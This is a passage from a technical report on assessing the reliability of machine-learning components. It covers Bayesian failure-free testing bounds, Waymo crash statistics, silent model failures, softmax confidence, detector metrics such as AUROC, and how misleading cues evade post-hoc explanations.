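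0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)^n / [0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)^n + 0.1 × (1 − 0.0001)^n]

Confidence reaches 95% after about 8,300 demands, far fewer than the 30,000 that the simple bound requires. If the evidence justifies only 50% confidence at the start, the assessor needs about 32,700 demands. The saving therefore comes entirely from the prior belief, which someone has to defend.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, worked out the least favourable prior for claims about future demands. To compare it with the uniform prior, they kept only how much belief the uniform prior places on probabilities of failure below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The table gives the total number of demands needed for each claim.

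| Claim | Uniform prior, no failures | Least favourable prior, no failures | Uniform prior, one failure | Least favourable prior, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next 46 demands succeed with 99% probability | 4,602 | 46,861 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| The next 500 succeed with 90% probability | 4,602 | 49,322 | 9,450 | 54,417 |
| The next 1,000 succeed with 82% probability | 4,602 | 51,882 | 9,681 | 56,634 |

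The three figures from 46,861 to 51,882 are the numbers of demands needed to support three different claims about the future. They are not the numbers needed to show that p is below 1 in 10,000, which is only a boundary in the assessor's prior beliefs. Under the uniform prior, 4,602 demands are enough for all three claims, but the least favourable prior depends on the claim, so the figures differ. They are high because this assessor starts with very little confidence in the component. Under the uniform prior, the probability that p is below 1 in 10,000 is only 1 in 10,000.

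The columns for one failure are relevant even after developers correct the fault that caused it. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, which showed that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume the correction changed nothing than to start counting again from zero, as developers may want to do. This is sensible advice for trained models because retraining is unpredictable.

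A prior can also be too vague to be useful. If the assessor divides the possible values of p into only two ranges, the least favourable prior treats the component as either perfect or almost always wrong. A single failure rules out perfection, and no number of later successes can then restore any confidence. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that the component is very reliable but not perfect. For a trained model, only the evidence of high reliability is difficult to obtain.

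### Logs that do not record the type of failure

A conservative method can still give an optimistic estimate if its data are incomplete. Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine logs that record when a component failed but not how. For their safety monitor, a false positive is an unnecessary intervention, and a false negative allows a dangerous manoeuvre.

A detailed log of 50,000 classifications might record two false positives, two false negatives and 49,996 correct results. A less detailed log of the same classifications would record four failures but not their types. With the detailed log, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a false negative is about 1 in 7,900. With the less detailed log, an assessor has to allow for the possibility that all four failures were false negatives, which raises the bound to about 1 in 5,500.

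The study's main results come from scenarios with much stricter requirements. If the monitor has not failed, not knowing the types of failure makes no difference, because there are no failures to sort by type. But if the monitor makes about 900 billion classifications without an error and then makes an error, an assessor who knows its type may need about 10 trillion further failure-free classifications to regain 95% confidence, while one who knows only that a failure occurred needs roughly a thousandth as many.

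Knowing whether a monitor's failure was a false negative or a false positive leads to less confidence in the monitor than knowing only that it failed. Suppose the failure was a false negative. The assessor's evidence may not exclude the possibility that a good monitor's errors are rare and nearly all false positives. In that case, even one false negative suggests that this is not a good monitor. An assessor who does not know the type of failure cannot draw this conclusion and regains confidence too easily. If the assessor can set a lower limit only for the two kinds of error together, and not for each one, no number of further successes is enough to restore confidence.

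Salako and Muhammad also give a remedy for failures of unknown type. If there are two, the assessor calculates the confidence for two false positives, for two false negatives and for one of each, and then uses the lowest result. This keeps the claim conservative, but the confidence may be lower than a complete log would have supported.

The factor of a thousand is a worst case for a monitor that may fail only about once in nine billion classifications, so it doesn't mean that estimates from ordinary logs are a thousand times too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad describe their targets as illustrative. For a model that fails on 1% of inputs, the more practical reason to record the type of error is that one type may be a nuisance and the other may kill somebody.

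### Language models and teams of agents

Developers usually report a language model's performance as its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how likely a model is to complete a particular user's next tasks. They divide tasks into domains, such as programming and reading comprehension, and weight the success rate in each domain by how often the user's tasks fall in it. They also use a range of priors instead of a single one, so the estimate is a range of probabilities.

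GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model and one of those tested, solved on average about 45% of the tasks in two programming benchmarks and 73% in two reading benchmarks. A user whose tasks are 80% programming and 20% reading would therefore see a success rate of about 50%, while a user with the reverse proportions would see about 67%. The relative gap widens over several tasks, since the chance of ten successes in a row is about 0.1% for the first user and 2% for the second.

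Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no records of actual use, so they set the weights by the size of each benchmark. Their experiment therefore shows how the method works but does not measure how reliable these models are for any real user. The method also assumes that each task begins in a new session with no memory of earlier tasks. It does not suit agents, which are language models that carry out a series of steps on their own, because an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

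Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, extended the approach to several agents working together. Their system looks up a chemical on the European Chemicals Agency's website and extracts its official hazard statements. An output counts as correct only if the whole set of statements matches the agency's record. They gave the same saved pages to three models and kept each statement that a majority of the models reported.

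If v is the probability that the voting step itself fails, the probability that the whole system fails is:

v + (1 − v) × probability that at least two of the three models fail

Adding models therefore cannot reduce the probability of failure below the minimum set by the voting step. The formula slightly overestimates this probability, since the vote can still be correct when two models leave out different statements. The table shows the results, and its calculated row assumes that v is 0.1%.

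| System | Failures in the test | Estimated probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three models | Not applicable | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Majority vote, estimated from its own results | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

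Voting protected the system against its weakest model but was not clearly better than using the best model alone. If the voting step failed on 5% of demands, the system's probability of failure would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%, hardly better than the middle model's. The vote failed only once in the test, because a server error lost one model's answer. The other two models then had to agree, but one had left out a statement.

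The ranges in the table reflect only the choice of prior, and the true uncertainty is much larger. The 90 runs per model came from nine chemicals, each submitted ten times. If the runs were 90 independent demands, GPT-5-mini's perfect record would support a 95% upper bound of 3.3% on its probability of failure. If they amount to only nine, the bound is 28%. Tunctürk and colleagues repeated their analysis with each chemical counted once, and the ranges for the vote and for the best model then overlapped. They had also chosen the nine chemicals for convenience and assumed how often each kind would occur in use. Their study shows how to calculate the reliability of such a team, but not whether voting helps.

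### What test driving and fleet records can show

In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued that testing could not feasibly establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Showing a rate below one failure per billion hours with 95% confidence takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single system. They also rejected combining several separately written programs as a shortcut, because showing that the programs fail independently would take a similar amount of testing.

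Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year using Bayesian reasoning. An assessor who starts with little knowledge and then sees a system run for a long time without failure can give it only about a 50% chance of running that long again without failure. The formula for the uniform prior gives the same result when m equals n. Without other strong evidence, a year of failure-free operation therefore supports only a modest claim about the next year.

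Kalra and Paddock applied the failure-free bound to automated cars in 2016. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

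Fleets have since become much larger. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). At that pace, it covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had analysed over 270 million miles driven without a human driver. About three deaths would be expected over that distance at the national average rate, so even zero deaths would be borderline evidence of a lower death rate. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take Waymo about 40 years at its present pace.

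The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. Waymo reported 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles up to March 2026, against 0.23 for human drivers in the same areas. Over 220.6 million miles, that is about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. The rate is uncertain with so few crashes, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is about a sixth of the human rate.

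Waymo's figures up to June show 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death and 82% fewer crashes with any injury, a difference of 841 crashes. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) describes these crashes as injuries in its headline, but one crash can injure several people.

A record with no serious crashes is stronger evidence of safety when it covers more miles. Waymo had no crashes with a serious injury or death in Atlanta, Austin or Los Angeles up to March 2026. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes on average over the same distance in Atlanta, so they would have had a 30% chance of having none. That chance is about 7% for Austin and less than 0.1% for Los Angeles, so only the Los Angeles record is strong evidence by itself that Waymo has fewer of these crashes than human drivers.

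An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, also found that Waymo's robotaxis crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception.

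Waymo reports a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but this figure covers only crashes with a reported injury. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises it to account for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. These adjustments are reasonable, but the result depends on them. Waymo does not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and none of the cities has much snow.

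The data strongly support the claim that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they operate. They don't establish the same for snow, other cities or other companies' cars. The data also combine many months of driving, during which the software and service areas changed, so they are better evidence about Waymo's operation as a whole than about its latest software version.

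A fleet's crash record also doesn't show the failure probability of a single machine-learning component. If the pedestrian detector misses someone in one image but finds them in the next, and the car brakes in time, the miss doesn't appear in the record.

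## Why model failures are hard to notice, and how detectability is measured

A trained model's wrong outputs usually look just like its right ones, which makes both the detectability score in an FMEA and the detection probability in the formula for expected harm hard to estimate.

### What counts as detection

A failure counts as detected only if a person or device able to act on it identifies it early enough to prevent the harm. In the Tempe crash, the software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the operator to do anything useful.

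The person also needs the power to intervene. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, notes that human intervention gives limited protection when operators lack information, time or authority. For example, a night technician who sees that a model has overlooked a bleed can't prevent the harm if they aren't allowed to change the order in which radiologists read the scans.

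People or devices can discover a failure at four points:

| Point | How the missed tumour could come to light | Whom this can protect |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Developers compare the model's marks on test scans with the experts' labels | Everyone the same weakness would have affected |
| Automatically in operation | A program flags the scan as unlike the training data | This patient |
| By the user | The radiologist sees the tumour | This patient |
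| Afterwards, from outcomes | The patient develops symptoms and the hospital looks at the old scan again | Later patients only |

Testing before release helps only if the developers then correct the weaknesses it finds or restrict the model's use. Those changes lower the probability of failure. The detection probability concerns failures that still occur in use, so a team that also raises it because of good testing counts the testing twice.

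Detectability ratings are common in manufacturing, where inspectors can examine every unit. In an example from MD+DI, a leak test finds badly glued catheters before they reach a patient. Developers cannot check a model's results this way before release, because the model produces a patient's result only once a hospital is using it. Until then, they can only test the model on other people's scans.

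### Why a wrong output gives no warning

When a conventional program cannot open a file, it usually stops or returns an error code that other software can respond to. A trained model can fail silently because it multiplies and adds numbers, which works for any image of the right size. If a hospital accidentally sends a knee scan to a model that detects lung tumours, the model still returns "tumour" or "no tumour", without crashing or returning an error code.

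Some models answer questions about an image even when there is no image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from late 2025 about images without supplying any. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses of non-existent medical images were skewed towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. If an upload failed, a model could therefore produce a detailed and alarming report.

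Developers can train vision-language models to decline to answer when an image is blank or wrong. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), training reduced the share of answers based on such images from 45–88%, depending on the model, to 3–18%. The models no longer answered questions about blank images. Most of the remaining failures involved the wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's scan, which users are also less likely to notice than a blank image. The trained models also declined to answer questions about some valid images.

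A model's warning can fail to reach the user. *Hearsay* (2026) describes models that wrote in their reasoning that the image was missing but still filled in the diagnosis field. This happened in 66% of the diagnoses that Anthropic's Claude invented in the setting where diagnoses varied most with the patient's demographic details. If hospital software reads only the diagnosis field, its users won't see the warning.

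A language model can also hide a failure elsewhere in the system. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system over eight weeks. In one of them, a logging bug saved an error page where the model's news input should have been. The model turned the page into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. All the automatic tests had passed, and the system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

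Wu selected only silent incidents, which lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the output eventually noticed about 70% of them. Wu could not count failures that nobody had found, so this figure is not the share of all silent failures that users notice. Wu also designed and ran the system, and most users know much less about theirs.

The true answer may arrive late or never. After a false positive, a biopsy may show within days that the tissue is healthy. After a false negative, the patient may not be examined again until symptoms appear, and if the patient moves away, the hospital may never learn of the model's mistake. Outcome records can therefore make a model seem to raise too many false alarms and miss hardly anything.

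### Softmax confidence

Many classifiers report a confidence with each output, which looks like the missing warning sign. The network first computes a score for each possible class. A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

confidence in class i = e^(score of class i) / sum of e^(score) over all classes

If "no tumour" scores 5 and "tumour" scores 1, the confidence in "no tumour" is e^5 / (e^5 + e^1), or 98%. If the scores are 1 and −3, it is also 98%, because only the difference between them matters. An unfamiliar image may therefore get low scores for both classes and still produce high confidence. The model has to classify even a knee scan as "tumour" or "no tumour", because it has no class for "neither".

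A model can also give a wrong answer with a high confidence score on a familiar kind of image. If dense tissue hides a tumour, the scan may closely resemble the healthy scans in the training data, so "no tumour" gets a high score. The score reflects how strongly the model's calculation favours one class, and the weakness that causes the error can also make the score high. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) cites other researchers' warnings about this, including a 2016 remark that people often wrongly read softmax output as the model's confidence.

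Softmax also discards information. One image classifier studied in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) summarises each image as 768 numbers before choosing a class. For any given image, the confidence responds to small changes along only one direction in this 768-dimensional space. The other 767 directions may contain signs that the image is unusual, though this doesn't follow from the mathematics. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) points out that softmax sometimes returns exactly 1.0 for many inputs, so the score can't show which of them to check first.

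Confidence is still useful for roughly sorting cases by risk of failure. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) tested a model that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs. The model failed on 64% of image pairs in the least confident quarter and 6% in the most confident quarter. But within each quarter, confidence was little better than chance at separating failures from successes. A system that accepted only the most confident quarter would still be wrong on 6% of the pairs it accepted, and the confidence scores would give little indication of which ones.

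Users may also want to read the confidence as a probability. A model is well calibrated if it is right on about 90% of the cases to which it gives 90% confidence. Calibration is separate from ranking. If a model gives 99% confidence to every correct output and 98% to every wrong one, it ranks them perfectly, but its probabilities are badly off.

Older networks tended to be overconfident, but *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that newer image models are often underconfident on familiar data. Their calibration improved on degraded images, even though their accuracy fell. Not every model behaves this way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images and adjusted their confidence with a standard method fitted on clear images. Under heavy simulated cloud, one model's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 40 percentage points both before and after the adjustment. A manufacturer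 therefore has to measure calibration under the conditions it expects in use.

Language models can express confidence in words, which differs from softmax confidence and may be less informative. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested the small on-device model that Apple offers developers in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 99%, yet 68% of its answers were both highly confident and wrong.

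Pandey and colleagues also compared the model's confident right and wrong answers on 15 visible features, such as length, readability and hedging words, and found almost no difference. They conclude that users have no cues for telling the two apart. This is too strong for users who know the subject, because the features describe only the style of an answer, and these users can also judge its content.

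### Measuring a detector

Suppose a model processes 10,000 cases and fails on 100. A detector, which may be a program or a person, catches 80% of the failures and raises false alarms on 5% of the 9,900 correct outputs:

failures caught: 100 × 0.8 = 80

failures undetected: 100 − 80 = 20

false alarms: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

all alarms: 80 + 495 = 575

share of alarms that are real: 80 / 575 = 14%

Staff have to check 575 alarms to find 80 failures, so 86% of the alarms are false. The false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that trigger an alarm, is only 5% here. People who confuse these two figures will greatly overestimate how likely an alarm is to indicate a real failure.

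Improving the model makes each alarm less likely to be real. If the model fails on only 10 of the 10,000 cases, the same detector raises 8 real alarms and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% are real. Staff may then reasonably start to ignore the alarms, which lowers the detection probability.

Late alarms also lower the detection probability. If 20 of the 80 real alarms come after the physician has decided on treatment, only 60 of the 100 failures are caught in time. The detection probability is then 60%, and the number of failures that can cause harm doubles from 20 to 40. A team therefore has to set a deadline for alarms before it counts detected failures.

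Most automatic detectors give each case a score, and the hospital chooses the threshold above which it accepts the model's output. Coverage is the share of cases it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. In the example, the hospital accepts 9,425 cases, or 94%. Of these, 20 are wrong, so the selective risk is 0.21%, compared with 1% without a detector. With a stricter threshold, the hospital might accept only 5,000 cases, 5 of them wrong, for a selective risk of 0.1%. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

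In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), generalized risk is the number of undetected failures divided by all cases, including those the system rejected. At the stricter threshold it is 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. A patient whose result the system has accepted would want to know the selective risk, while a hospital that wants to estimate its total harm needs the generalized risk. Generalized risk is also part of the formula for expected harm:

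probability of failure × (1 − detection probability) = 1% × 20% = 0.2%

A risk-coverage curve depends on both the model's accuracy and the detector's ability to flag errors. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) gives the example of an ensemble, which combines several models and is usually more accurate than one, so its curve may be lower even if it is no better at flagging its errors.

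These counts give every failure equal weight. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, point out that overlooking a pedestrian on the pavement is less dangerous than other misses. They measure how much hazard a monitor removes, how much remains and how much useful work the system loses. In the hospital example, if the 80 detected failures are badly drawn outlines and the 20 undetected ones are missed tumours, detecting 80% of failures prevents very little harm.

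### Why AUROC is not a detection probability

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen failure as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct output. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. For the Apple model, Pandey and colleagues measured 0.47 for stated confidence and 0.55 for the 15 visible features together.

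Two detectors can have the same AUROC and catch very different numbers of failures. If detector A ranks 80 of the 100 failures above every correct output and scatters the other 20 at random among the correct outputs, its AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If detector B ranks every failure above 90% of the correct outputs but below the other 10%, its AUROC is also 0.9.

If the hospital can tolerate false alarms on 5% of correct outputs, A catches 81 failures and B catches none. If it can tolerate slightly more than 10%, B catches all 100 and A catches 82. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) also warns that methods with equal AUROC can have different concentrations of high-confidence errors.

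AUROC also doesn't depend on how often the model fails. If a worse model failed on 1,000 of the 10,000 cases and the detector still caught 80% of them, 200 failures would go undetected instead of 20, but the AUROC would be the same.

A risk assessment needs the share of failures that the detector catches in time at the threshold the hospital will use, preferably for each kind of failure. To measure that share on a model that fails in 1% of cases, testers need about 10,000 labelled cases to collect 100 failures. Even then, if the detector catches 80 of the 100, the true detection probability could plausibly be between about 71% and 87%, so the expected number of undetected failures is uncertain by a factor of about two.

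### Diagnostic coverage for hardware and for models

Engineers have an established way to measure fault detection in hardware. They list the faults that a part can have, such as a broken wire or a memory bit stuck at zero, then introduce these faults deliberately and count how many the automatic tests find, which gives an estimate of diagnostic coverage. According to *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), this figure often determines whether a car's electronics meet the required integrity level. Injecting every possible fault into a complex chip would be impractical, so engineers choose which ones to test from a known set.

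*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) suggests injecting faults into a neural network by randomly altering its weights, or learned parameters. This shows whether the tests detect damage to the network, but not whether they detect the errors it makes when undamaged.

To inject an ordinary model error, testers would need an input that causes it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who worked on a runway detector for landing aircraft, write in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers cannot directly trace most faults to particular inputs. Tracing them is especially hard when the inputs resemble the training data and fall within the intended conditions of use. Engineers can list fog, glare and a new camera as possible causes of failure, but not all the ordinary-looking images on which the detector will fail.

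Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, provoked failures in a driving simulator by adding rain, fog and glare and partly hiding pedestrians behind street furniture. Their pedestrian detector failed silently in 31 of 100 such runs, and a monitor caught 29 of these failures. In the other two, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, which the monitor had no rule against. The monitor's 94% detection rate therefore applies to the mix of failures that these conditions provoked.

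Yang and Wang attribute the two misses to a gap in the specification rather than to the monitor, and propose adding a rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. But a monitor could apply this rule only if it had already identified the object as a pedestrian, so specifying a kind of failure does not necessarily make it detectable.

### Silent failures in public incident reports

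In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) examined 36 publicly documented AI incidents from court records, regulatory filings, company reports and the press, and classed 19 (53%) as silent. In these cases no monitoring alert went off, and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

| Kind of failure | Incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
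| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 62% | 72 hours |
| Integration of the model with other software | 10 | 40% | 48 hours |
| Evaluation, where the measurements themselves are faulty | 5 | 100% | 720 hours |
| Infrastructure, such as an overloaded server | 4 | 0% | 2 hours |
| Model drift, or changed behaviour over time | 4 | 50% | 120 hours |
| All | 36 | 53% | 72 hours |

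The contrast between infrastructure and evaluation failures is plausible, since an overloaded server produces error messages and a faulty measurement does not. But the comparison is based on only four infrastructure incidents and five evaluation incidents. Bajaj also describes the difference in detection time as six orders of magnitude, although the medians differ by a factor of 360, which is less than three orders of magnitude.

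The 53% figure depends on how Bajaj chose and labelled the incidents. Evaluation failures are silent by definition in this scheme, and without them the share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj labelled all the incidents alone. A second expert checked 20 of them and agreed every time on the kind of failure, but this agreement doesn't cover whether the failures were silent. One of the paper's definitions requires a silent failure to stay undiscovered for weeks or months, but another does not. The sources also include the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon system, which was conventional accounting software.

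The true share of silent failures may be lower than in this sample, because failures that an alarm stops within minutes seldom reach a court or a newspaper. It may also be higher, because failures that nobody has discovered are missing from the sample. Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

The mix of failures differs between collections of incidents. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) studied 156 serious incidents at a large language-model service. About 60% were failures of the software that runs the models. Wu describes such failures as inherently easy to notice because they make the service slow or unavailable.

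A team also can't use 53% as the share of failures that go undetected, because Bajaj's study covers known incidents, most of them serious. A detection probability must account for all of a component's failures, including those that someone caught before they became incidents.

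## How limited interpretability impairs the detection of failures

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs. People catch many errors in hand-written software by examining the reasons for an output, but they mostly can't do this with a trained model.

### What people cannot check

If a hand-written program diagnosed pneumonia partly by which hospital took the X-ray, a reviewer could find the line responsible and object to it, even if the program passed every test, but a trained model has no such line. Training favours anything that reduces error on the training examples, so the model can come to rely on a misleading cue, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the data but has no medical connection with it. The usual test on held-back examples doesn't reveal this, because those examples come from the same collection and the cue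 is just as useful there.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a model for hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the image. Badgeley and colleagues (2019) measured the model's AUROC at 0.78 for ranking images with a fracture above images without one. When they chose test images so that fractures were equally common across patient characteristics and hospital factors such as the scanner, the AUROC fell to 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

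During use, a person can check an answer by repeating the task or by examining the reasons for it. If a program prints a dose together with the weight it used, 80 kg, a nurse treating a small child will notice the mistake without recalculating the dose. A lesion detector that leaves a scan unmarked shows no reasons, so the radiologist can check the result only by reading the whole scan, which takes about as long as working without the model.

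*What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a consultant's column in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a drug manufacturing case in which reviewers missed a model's errors. A company used the model to rate the risk of deviations (departures from approved manufacturing procedures). Quality staff approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. A periodic review then compared the sites and found that one never received a high rating. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. The model gave low or medium ratings to reports that lacked words such as "sterile", and some of those deviations should have been rated high. If the reviewers had seen that a rating depended on a missing word, they might have caught the first error rather than finding the problem after months of results.

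When engineers find the cause of a failure in the code, they know which other inputs it affects. When a model misses a tumour, they have to guess what the scan shares with others on which the model will fail, such as dense tissue or a particular scanner, and test each guess on more labelled scans. Suppose the model misses 1% of tumours in general and 5% of those in dense tissue. A test on 100 tumours in dense tissue has about a 25% probability of producing three or fewer misses, which the engineers could attribute to chance.

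At a March 2025 workshop held by the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, participants noted that regulators are less able to predict failures when they lack insight into how an algorithm works (MHRA, *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*).

### A pneumonia model in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues documented a misleading cue in detail in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). They trained models on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They then tested each model on held-back images from its own training sources and on images from Indiana University's hospital network.

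| Training images from | AUROC on images from the same source | AUROC on images from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both sources looked far better than the other two, but most of its advantage disappeared in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in about 34% of Mount Sinai's images and 1% of NIH's. As a result, roughly 91% of all the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the images without pneumonia. A model that knew nothing about lungs and simply ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would achieve:

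0.91 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.91 × 0.20 + 0.09 × 0.80) = about 0.86

The first term covers pairs in which the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, which this model always ranks correctly. The second covers pairs from the same hospital, which it ranks no better than chance. Zech and colleagues obtained 0.861 when they sorted the actual test images this way.

A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right more than 99.9% of the time. Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced an output, highlighted areas that included the metal markers technicians place in the corner to show left and right. When the researchers made pneumonia ten times as common in one hospital's training images as in the other's, the pneumonia model's score on images from those two hospitals rose, but its score on images from Indiana did not.

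The model had also learned some real signs of disease, since it did better in Indiana than either model trained on a single source. But a manufacturer that relied on the internal test would have expected 0.93 there, and staff could not have told from individual outputs that the model was doing worse. Zech and colleagues found the problem by testing at another hospital and by suspecting a particular cue. The heat maps then helped them see how a network could recognise the hospital.

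### Whether explanations reveal an unknown cue

A post-hoc explanation is one that a separate method produces after a model has given its output. If such explanations revealed misleading cues, reviewers could catch those cues without being able to read the model itself. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether they do by building cues into the data. In one collection of hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the images of all children who had not reached puberty, then trained a model to estimate the age group. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background as cues.

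To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had placed in other groups and counted how many moved to the group associated with the cue. They called a model defective if more than 85% moved and sound if fewer than 10% did. This test is simple and convincing, but it requires knowing the cue.

The researchers examined three methods: heat maps; a method that measures how strongly a model responds to a concept chosen by the user; and a method that ranks the training images by their influence on an output. Heat maps and the concept method could show the model's reliance on a visible cue when the researchers already knew to look for it, but neither worked well for the blurred background.

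Heat maps also raised false alarms. The maps for the tagged hand X-rays were scored on their similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. The defective model's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81, but the sound model's maps scored 0.46 to 0.61 even though that model ignored the tag. A reviewer who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't conclude that the model uses it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers told only some participants that the model might rely on a misleading cue. The table gives the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

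| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept method | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who received no warning, those who saw an explanation rated the defective model a point lower than those who saw none, but their rating of 3 was an undecided answer. People shown influential training images also gave the sound model a 3. Only people who had received a warning and used the concept method tended to reject the defective model. The task was also easier than a hospital task, since most people know what a dog looks like.

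Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations do contain information about misleading cues, even if people can't see it. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of model had produced it, then tested the classifier on new models. On one dataset of simple shapes, it was right 71% to 89% of the time, depending on the cue and the explanation method, compared with 50% for guessing. Explanations that showed influential training images gave the highest accuracy, although they had helped people least in the earlier study.

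The classifier that Cardozo and colleagues present as detecting unknown cues had been trained on 70 models that relied on the very cue in question. A hospital has one model and no defective ones to compare it with. Their result shows that better methods may be possible, but it does not show that a reviewer can use one today.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice with explanations

Noticing that a model is wrong about a particular patient is a different task from finding that the model is defective. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested the first task in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). They gave 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Each clinician assessed two patients without a model's predictions,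 then assessed others with them. Half of these predictions came from a standard model and half from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw heat maps.

Working alone, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The table shows how the predictions changed this.

| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
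|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

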